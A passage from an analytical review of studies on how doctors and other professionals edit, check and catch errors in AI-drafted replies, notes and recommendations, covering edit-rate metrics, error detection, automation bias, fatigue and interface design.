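| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% | 11% |

Neurologists relied on drafts for twice as large a share of their replies as kidney specialists did. Counting only the drafts they started from would miss this difference, because both groups kept about two thirds of those drafts, and when they kept one, the median reply used about 90% of its words. The oncology figure comes from only eight kept drafts, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

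This pattern also appears outside medicine. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) covers analysts who investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks and write a report to close each case. An AI system drafted the reports for 108 cases. The median reuse score was 96.7% but the mean was 85.5%, because analysts kept most drafts nearly whole and replaced much of the text in a smaller group. They used 35 drafts word for word and wrote 10 reports from scratch. The researchers concluded that analysts rarely edit drafts and instead make a nearly binary choice to accept or reject them.

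*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians who use the AI scribe only for the sections of a note they consider reliable. A clinician could write the difficult assessment themselves, keep the AI's account of the patient's history, and have a very low edit rate for the AI text. This kind of selection happens even earlier at the crisis hotline, where counsellors decide whether to request a draft at all. It matters less in the Ghana system, where officers had to approve or modify each recommendation.

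### How much editing would there be without selection?

Researchers can estimate how much a clinician would edit an AI draft by comparing it with a reply that a clinician wrote without seeing it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, built a tool that splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for matching content in the draft. It then calculates how much of the draft the clinician could keep and how much of the clinician's reply the draft covers. It combines the two into a score, which the researchers interpret as the expected reduction in editing work.

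The best commercial model, a version of Google's Gemini, scored 0.26. About 20% of its drafts' content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 43% of that reply. So in this comparison, a doctor turning a draft into their own reply would have to delete most of the draft and add more than half of the reply.

Clinicians were no better than the software at predicting what another clinician would write. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Clinicians agreed more on broad themes, such as whether to offer reassurance or ask about symptoms, where the score was 0.62. Two doctors can evidently write quite different replies to the same message, and both may be acceptable.

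The expected editing load is therefore much higher than the editing researchers observe in drafts people keep. Selection probably explains part of the gap. Doctors may also accept a reply that is good enough but differs from what they would have written, in which case light editing doesn't show that the draft matched their own judgement. For example, a doctor might have asked about a patient's sleep but see no reason to add the question to a sensible draft.

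Some differences matter more, as in Dartmouth's example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who read the draft first might have thought of pregnancy anyway, or might have just added a friendlier greeting and sent the diet advice.

Seegmiller and colleagues did not watch anyone edit a draft, so their figure is an estimate of the work needed to reach a particular reply. The comparison used 100 partly invented messages, and paid clinicians wrote the reference replies without the usual time pressure. The score also weights deletions and additions equally, although a doctor can delete a paragraph in a second and may need a minute to write one.

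### What word counts miss

The small edit in the Dutch example changes three weeks to four, but a small edit can also reverse the advice. If a 100-word reply to a patient includes the instruction "stop taking your blood thinner before the operation", inserting "do not" reverses it with an edit rate of about 2%.

Real notes contain errors of this size. Physicians at Davis reported drafts that gave the wrong dose of a medicine, wrongly said a patient had diabetes, or told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain when nobody had proposed it. They rated the risk from these errors as 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Correcting the dose might change one number in a note of several hundred words.

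Guo and colleagues give examples of equally short edits. One clinician changed the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to "500 mg". Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", so the next doctor can see that the cause is still uncertain.

Common similarity measures can miss such changes. ROUGE-1, one of the scores in the Groningen study, counts the individual words two texts share and ignores their order. "Take ibuprofen, not aspirin" and "Take aspirin, not ibuprofen" therefore count as a perfect match.

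The crisis hotline study used BLEU, which usually compares sequences of up to four words and gives identical texts a score of 1. Pham and colleagues treated any message above 0.9 as not substantially edited, after finding that the edits in examples they checked were typically very minor. But on the usual version of the score, inserting "not" into the middle of a 40-word message gives about 0.93, so that message would have counted as not substantially edited.

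The words that people keep may also be the least important ones. Hu and colleagues describe a study of drafted replies in which physicians kept the pleasantries but made substantive edits to the rest. In the cybersecurity cases, the most common partial edit removed only the recommended action, leaving the analysis and nearly all of the text intact.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch gets a reuse score of about 50%, presumably because two reports on the same case share many terms. A score of 75% would then be halfway between a complete rewrite and an exact copy, though it sounds like light editing.

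The Groningen figures are even harder to interpret because they depend on how overlap is measured. For the 302 drafts that physicians mostly discarded, the median overlap with the sent reply was 1% on BLEU and 58% on ROUGE-1. The researchers used BLEU to decide which drafts counted as discarded. If they had used ROUGE-1, physicians would have appeared to keep more than half of the words.

The "words adjusted" measure compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply. It is 51% for drafts that physicians opened and mostly discarded, and 46% for replies they began from a blank page, so the second group seems to have edited the draft less even though they never started from it.

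Word counts can also exaggerate an edit. Guo and colleagues found clinicians turning long paragraphs into bullet points and moving a patient's social history to another part of the note. A program that compares the texts in order may record dozens of deletions and insertions, even though the next doctor would treat the patient the same way. Researchers could avoid both problems by separately counting edits that change a drug, dose, test or diagnosis, or that add or remove a "not", and reporting how many drafts had at least one.

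## Do publishers correct the drafts that are wrong?

Publishers often release AI drafts that contain serious mistakes. In the study most like an everyday inbox, primary care doctors corrected only about a third of the errors, and some edited a wrong reply without removing its mistake. Doctors did much better in an intensive care simulation, where they chose a dose before seeing the software's and stopped most of its dangerous recommendations. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with planted errors, so the detection rates are only a rough guide to ordinary practice.

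### Twenty doctors and four wrong replies

Biro and colleagues tested detection directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

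- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four.

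The four errors were about equally hard for the doctors to catch. The 20 doctors had 80 chances between them to correct an error, and they missed about 53. At least 13 doctors missed each error, so no error can have been missed by many more than 13. Five doctors caught the child's ketoacidosis, so they were no better at catching a medical emergency than a typo.

A more recent study, reported in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), also found that junior clinicians were no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. They detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and about 13% of them detected none.

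The inbox study also shows why an edit is poor evidence of checking. Seven to nine doctors sent each of the four wrong drafts unedited. The other 11 to 13 edited it, but at most seven of them fixed the error, so at least four doctors per draft edited the reply and left the mistake in. The edit rate for these drafts was 55 to 65%, roughly twice the detection rate.

After the exercise, 18 of the 20 doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 15 agreed that they were safe to use. Most of these doctors had just sent wrong advice to simulated patients. This fits the idea that trust leads to less checking, but the study can't test it because only two doctors didn't agree that the drafts were trustworthy, which is too few for a comparison.

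Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts lowered the doctors' vigilance. That is plausible, but every doctor saw the same mix of good and bad drafts, so the study doesn't show whether a different mix would have changed the result. The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes the AI caused. A doctor who reads about a vomiting child and thinks of a stomach virus will see nothing to correct in a draft that says the same, but would have given the same wrong advice without the AI.

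### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real patients comes from the Penda Health clinics in Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when the clinics were using an earlier version of AI Consult, the GPT-4o tool with red and yellow warnings discussed above. In this version, clinicians pressed a button to get written advice on their notes and could ignore it. Kenyan physicians then compared the notes from before and after the advice.

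The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). They classed 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

| What happened to the harmful recommendation | Visits | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician appeared to adopt it fully | 25 | 22% |
| The clinician appeared to adopt it partly | 42 | 37% |
| The clinician did not act on it | 48 | 42% |

Harmful content therefore appeared in the final record of 67 of the 115 visits (58%). Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

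In 917 visits (62%), the Kenyan clinicians made no changes that the reviewers could trace to the AI. They had written the notes themselves, so leaving a note unchanged meant not taking up the AI's advice, which is closer to overriding it. In the inbox study, by contrast, a doctor who sent a drafted reply unchanged had accepted every word of it. Some of the Kenyan clinicians' decisions were probably mistakes, because in 362 visits they continued with a risky plan although the AI had given helpful guidance.

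Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The comparison is probably misleading, because some of the harmful content was in the clinicians' notes before they asked the AI. The researchers audited the cases that reviewers had flagged as major and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down.

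Clinicians who ignored the AI completely could produce the same pattern. Suppose the AI endorses ten mistakes in the notes and objects to ten others, and the clinicians never change a word. All twenty mistakes stay in the final record, so reviewers could count 100% of the harmful advice as adopted, while 0% of the beneficial advice was adopted.

Some of the harm did come from the AI. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. But the audit covered only the 37 major cases, and one reviewer contributed 10 of them, so it is unclear in how many of the 67 visits the harm came from the AI. The safest reading is that the AI introduced harmful content in at most 67 visits, and probably fewer.

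The 42% of harmful recommendations that clinicians didn't act on also shouldn't be read as a detection rate. Clinicians ignored most of the advice, good and bad, so some may have avoided a harmful recommendation without recognising that it was harmful.

The clinicians' own mistakes were the larger problem in these clinics. Reviewers found safety concerns in the original notes for 547 visits (37%), and the AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them.

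### Doctors who received wrong suggestions

In a record review, it is hard to tell whether the clinician or the AI made a mistake first. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving similar doctors different advice. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for one such trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half received the model's own suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

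Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

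These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the physicians did equally well on the other half, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong suggestions was presumably even larger.

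The physicians scored 90.5% and 76.1% for their first-choice diagnosis. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, a reasonable alternative earned half marks, so these scores aren't the shares of cases they got right.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap could reflect harm from flawed suggestions, the loss of help from correct ones, or both. If these physicians would have scored 74% on their own, the correct suggestions helped a great deal and the flawed ones did almost no harm, but if they would have scored 84%, the flawed suggestions caused nearly all of the gap.

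Another trial, of 111 medical students, did include a group that received no AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Experienced doctors may have more knowledge to check such explanations against.

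Research on mammograms suggests that experience helps radiologists catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

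| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A hospital that checked only those cases would have missed that its most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as its beginners to correct the wrong suggestions.

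### Does it matter that the advice came from AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue in a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from any source has this effect. If so, the trial shows only that bad advice misleads doctors, not that they defer to machines.

*Do as AI say* provides good evidence for their view. In the experiment, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine received advice on X-rays, some of it wrong, and were told that it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

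However, in the follow-up study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians given correct advice were more accurate when they thought it came from AI. The label can therefore affect how much people benefit from good advice. But the experiment didn't test wrong advice, so it isn't evidence that a mistake does more harm when people think it came from AI.

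Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be right about what the trial can show. To show a bias towards AI in particular, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook.

Their reply is less reassuring about human review, because patients who get the wrong advice are no better off if their doctor would also have believed a mistaken colleague. A drafting tool can also supply text for every message, while a doctor might ask a colleague about one difficult case in a week. The same model may repeat a mistake for hundreds of doctors.

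### A simulation in which doctors stopped most unsafe advice

Doctors caught far more errors in a mock intensive care unit in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse.

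For each patient, the doctors first chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones that recommended extreme doses.

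Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The 92% figure in the paper's abstract also counts unsafe recommendations that doctors did not stop but asked a senior colleague about. The senior colleague would probably have rejected these, but 83% is the better measure of what the doctors caught themselves.

This high detection rate came with many unnecessary corrections. Doctors stopped 47% of all the recommendations they saw, and about four in ten of the ones they stopped were safe. Some of these doctors may have been right to stop them, since nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis.

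Errors were easier to catch in the simulation than in the inbox study. The doctors in the simulation had already chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out, and the researchers asked them directly whether to stop it. They worked without time pressure and knew nobody had tested the system prospectively. In the inbox study, doctors had to notice a problem unprompted, and two of the four errors involved something the draft had missed. Festor and colleagues didn't vary these conditions, so their results don't show which mattered most.

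Rejecting a recommendation didn't always protect doctors from its influence. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the AI's dose:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose)

For example, a doctor who starts at 10 units, sees a recommendation of 50 and settles on 20 has an influence score of 0.25. That doctor has rejected the dangerous dose of 50 but still doubled the original dose. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although with 38 doctors the study could have missed a moderate difference. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would limit the danger on a real ward.

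Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that they recognised unsafe doses without investigating them. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but paid no more attention to its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. That may be enough to catch a wildly wrong dose, but catching a plausible dose that is wrong for a particular patient would require another look at the chart.

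### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Doctors might learn to correct an AI system by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered.

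The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. At the end, doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
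| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Doctors followed the labels in both experiments and still believed in them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, that belief was partly excusable, because the average doctor, by following the labels, withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so learned little about how such patients did without it. The doctor could compare treated patients across the two groups, but with about 27 in one and 17 in the other, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

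The doctors' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the average doctor treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and both groups recovered at roughly the same rate. A drug that deserved a rating of 50 would have produced an obvious difference.

Some doctors may have misjudged the drug for reasons that had little to do with AI. In both experiments, their average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the recovery rate after treatment. They may have reported how often treated patients got better and forgotten to compare them with untreated ones. But this wouldn't explain why they gave the other group a lower rating.

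Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been a reasonable response to uncertainty. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no knowledge of it, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In an earlier study by the same group, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to AI, which further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

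The doctors in these experiments learned each patient's outcome immediately. A doctor who sends a wrong reply may learn the outcome weeks later or never, so experience is probably an even weaker safeguard in a real inbox.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

The studies cover very different tasks, and in several of them no AI model produced the advice.

| Task | Source of the advice | How much of it was wrong |
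|---|---|---|
| Replying to patients | AI drafts | 4 of 18 drafts |
| Diagnosing written cases | GPT-4o, altered by researchers | 3 of 6 cases |
| Rating mammograms | Invented by researchers | 12 of 50 suggestions |
| Treating simulated sepsis | Invented by researchers | 2 of 6 recommendations |
| Treating an invented disease | Invented by researchers | The labels had no value |
| Treating patients in Kenya | GPT-4o | Potentially harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits |

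Errors were much more common in the simulations than in the Kenyan clinics. Biro and colleagues point out that people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, so doctors might catch an even smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A doctor who has read 200 good drafts has less reason to expect a problem in the next one than a doctor who has read only four.

But there are also reasons to expect better results in practice. Doctors may know the patient, and they are responsible if something goes wrong. They can also ignore a draft, as doctors in live pilots often did, and this must keep some bad drafts from being sent. Their edits to the drafts they do use are less reassuring, because many doctors in the inbox study edited a wrong reply and left the error in.

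The true detection rate for drafted replies could therefore be above or below one third. It is probably not close to 100%, because doctors missed many serious errors even when checking the replies was their only task.

Newer models are unlikely to make reviewers much better at catching a given mistake. In a second trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and researchers again planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured light that rated each suggestion, based on the verdicts of three other AI models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the others were evidently missing problems they could have caught. But the researchers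 chose the errors, so the trial doesn't measure how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes mistakes on its own.

More recent models still make errors. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study in which replies drafted by six commercial models often contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models, in which evidence supported only 60 to 65% of what each model wrote. Unsupported statements can still be true, so the other 35 to 40% is not an error rate.

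If newer models make fewer serious mistakes, patients could be safer even if doctors catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an older model makes a serious mistake in 60 of every 1,000 replies, and doctors correct a third of these. The other 40 reach patients. A newer model makes a serious mistake in only five of every 1,000, and doctors who have come to expect good drafts correct one, so four reach patients. Doctors now correct 20% of the serious mistakes instead of 33%, but a tenth as many reach patients.

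## Can fatigue or screen design explain low editing?

Both fatigue and screen design could explain low editing, but the evidence for design is much better. Experiments show that a prefilled draft changes what people write, and the steps needed to make an edit may affect how often people make one. Fatigue is plausible, but no published study appears to have tracked whether clinicians edit AI drafts less as a shift goes on. Tired doctors can also stop opening the tool, which would leave no edits to count.

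### What would show that tiredness reduces editing

The simplest evidence of fatigue would be that the same people edit less late in a shift, on busy days or after reviewing many drafts, provided the drafts are equally good throughout. Suppose a doctor changes 30 of 100 draft replies in the morning and 15 of 100 in the afternoon. If 30 drafts needed a change each time, the doctor missed at least 15 in the afternoon. But if the afternoon messages were mostly simple requests and only 15 drafts needed a change, the doctor may have been just as careful all day.

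Researchers could test whether fatigue lowers editing by giving doctors the same drafts in random order, so that each planted error sometimes came early and sometimes late. They would also have to record which drafts doctors skipped, because a tired doctor might use only the drafts that looked easy, and the edit rate would then fall because those drafts needed fewer changes.

Review times could also help show whether attention is waning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people start to review faster while approving at the same rate, or spend no longer on complex work than on simple work. Neither sign is proof, because people also get faster with practice.

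Researchers have rarely studied how clinicians edit AI drafts. Guo and colleagues note that few studies have compared real AI drafts with the notes clinicians finally signed. A review of AI scribes, *For the record*, found that measures of editing burden are uncommon. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, lists time pressure among the reasons clinicians may accept wrong suggestions, but it found no systematic prospective research on whether automation makes clinicians worse at noticing a system's errors.

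Research on other medical decisions doesn't settle whether fatigue explains low editing. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites one study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and another in which they prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Prescribing may be the easier choice for a tired doctor. However, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for decision fatigue in staff judgments at a national telephone advice service and didn't find it. They point out that most earlier studies searched existing records for patterns without registering their predictions first. So we can't assume that clinicians make worse decisions late in the day, let alone that they edit less.

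### Programmers who approve more AI code over time

The closest test comes from software, where human reviewers can approve a code change proposed by an AI agent or ask for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they requested fewer changes. They also put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines.

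The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so it probably doesn't just reflect better AI models. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

The paper concludes that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. As evidence that the code had not become easier to review, it reports that the typical change stayed the same size, but changes of the same size can differ in quality. Reviewers may have learned which tasks to give the AI and how to describe them. The later code would then deserve more approvals, and approvals would rise with experience, as the paper found. To rule this out, the paper would have needed a count of the bugs that got through review.

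A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments. Approval rates rose steadily, which fits gradual habituation and gradual learning about equally well.

Habituation also differs from tiredness, because a night's sleep should relieve tiredness but may not undo habituation. The reviewers averaged about 29 reviews each, probably spread over many days. Even if they did become habituated, the results don't show that people edit less at the end of a long day.

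### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

A recent trial tracked doctors' behavior during shifts, but it measured whether they used the AI tool at all, not how often they edited its recommendations. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week test of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so bad advice is unlikely to have put doctors off.

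The odds that a doctor opened the system fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17 to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, which tiredness within a shift can't easily explain. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the system was worth opening. They were still selective, with odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations.

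Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is a reasonable guess, but hours worked are only an indirect measure of tiredness. The department may have been busier later in the shift, and doctors about to leave may have been finishing with patients they had already assessed.

Even if fatigue was the cause, not using a tool is very different from accepting its output uncritically. Doctors who don't open the system lose its help, but they still make their own decisions and avoid its mistakes, which they would pass on to patients if they accepted everything unread.

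The two also affect the logged edit rate differently. Say an attentive doctor edits 20% of drafts, and the software produces 200 drafts during a shift. If the doctor gets tired and stops opening drafts after the first 100, they have edited 20 of 100, and the rate is still 20%. If they instead accept the second 100 without reading them, they have edited 20 of 200, and the rate falls to 10%. The trial is evidence that doctors may stop opening the system, but its data on use don't show whether those who kept opening it also checked its advice less.

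### Why research on alert fatigue doesn't carry over

Some studies of alerts link a heavier load with more overriding. Accepting a draft is often the quickest step, but low editing isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. A tired doctor can skip the draft, and an attentive one may find little to change.

Inattention to alerts and to drafts may also have opposite causes. Clinicians are thought to tire of alerts because so many are irrelevant or wrong, while people who review drafts may relax because so many are right. A hospital might therefore win back some attention by removing its worst alerts. Removing its worst drafts would spare patients some errors, but doctors might then look less carefully for the errors that remain.

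Carelessness also has different results with alerts than with drafts. A doctor who closes an alert without reading it usually falls back on a decision they have already made, while one who sends a draft without reading it may not have made any decision about that patient's question.

Fatigue could cause low editing, but researchers have barely tested this. The best evidence of a similar effect comes from the code-review studies, though better code could also explain their results.

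### Few edits can follow a long review

Reviewers may check AI output carefully and still change little of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports about how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content on average, but they didn't report saving time compared with writing by hand, which typically took at least 15 minutes per report. The researchers think the physicians felt obliged to check everything because they remained responsible for it.

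This was a tiny pilot with three physicians, and both results come from their own estimates. They recorded how much they had changed by choosing one of four bands, from "unmodified" to "more than 30%". They also rated the time and effort saved out of 10, where 5 meant no difference from writing by hand. The average was 4.79, and the physicians' individual averages were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. More than half the cases were urgent, so the physicians may have handled them with unusual care.

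Still, the pilot is a counterexample to the idea that few edits mean little checking. It can't show how common such reviews are. It also can't show whether a long review catches more mistakes, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured time from the computer log. The table covers replies in which physicians at the Dutch hospital kept more than about a tenth of the draft, grouped by length. All figures are medians.

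| Words in the draft | From last viewing the message to starting the reply | From starting the reply to sending it |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 56 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 53 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 100 | 55 seconds | 145 seconds |

Physicians spent about the same time before starting a reply whether the draft had 34 words or 100, but they took more than three times as long to finish the longest replies. They may have read the draft properly only after choosing it, so the time before starting is not enough by itself to show waning attention. An analyst needs both the time before starting and the time to finish to judge how long a review took, and even then can't tell reading from typing.

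Other studies disagree about whether AI drafts save time. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors spent about 73 seconds (28%) less on documentation when they used an AI scribe. They also had less to type, so the time saved doesn't mean they checked carelessly.

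People can also finish quickly because the drafts are good. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), 30 beginners wrote audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. They averaged 13.9 minutes with drafts from an improved system and 31.0 minutes with drafts from a basic one. Fatigue is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Skill may also matter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured how long workers took to submit a job application after asking an AI tool for a cover letter. Among those who had been weaker writers before the tool existed, 68% averaged less than a minute, compared with 51% of the stronger writers. Weaker writers may have seen less to improve in the letters, or cared less about improving them.

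Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. When short of time, they put finishing the task first. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from billing staff or lawyers reported putting more effort into corrections. Someone might therefore edit less because they are rushed, even if they aren't tired, or check a risky reply carefully despite being tired.

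### Three ways to answer a patient

*Editing with AI* gives direct evidence on how screen design affects editing. Nine doctors at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Three different doctors answered each question, one by writing from scratch, one by editing an AI draft directly, and one by telling the AI how to change the draft.

| | From scratch | Direct editing | Indirect editing |
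|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (24%) | 51 of 144 (35%) |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |

Doctors changed more drafts when they could give instructions (35% versus 24%), although each change took longer. They also rated this method as the least demanding. One doctor disliked direct editing because any new sentence had to match the AI's grammar and fit into the text. People may therefore avoid editing as much because it is awkward as because it takes time. The study had only nine doctors, though, so the difference could partly reflect individual habits or chance.

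The times in the table also imply that doctors spent an average of about 21 seconds on the drafts they left unchanged in direct editing. That is long enough to read a draft of about 60 words, the approximate length of these drafts, but leaves little time to think about what might be missing.

The draft itself had a bigger effect than the editing method. When doctors wrote from scratch, their answers were about a quarter as long as the ones they approved, so they were approving text they would not have written. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". He had evidently noticed the disagreement, so neither inattention nor agreement explains why he left it.

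Other doctors at the hospital, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm, so a default can reduce editing and still improve the answers.

### Telling people that AI wrote the draft

A screen can also state where a draft came from. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested the effect of this disclosure on 297 people with a background in computer science. Each edited three research abstracts and could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some participants received the original human-written abstracts and others AI versions. The researchers told half of each group which kind they had.

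| Average characters changed | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written abstract | 245 | 211 |

Telling participants that AI had written the abstract didn't significantly change how much they edited (p = 0.176). Telling them that a person had written it reduced their edits (p = 0.045), perhaps because they were reluctant to rewrite another author's work. Editing fell in both cases, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the two labels have different effects. It is better evidence that an "AI-written" label won't make people edit much more.

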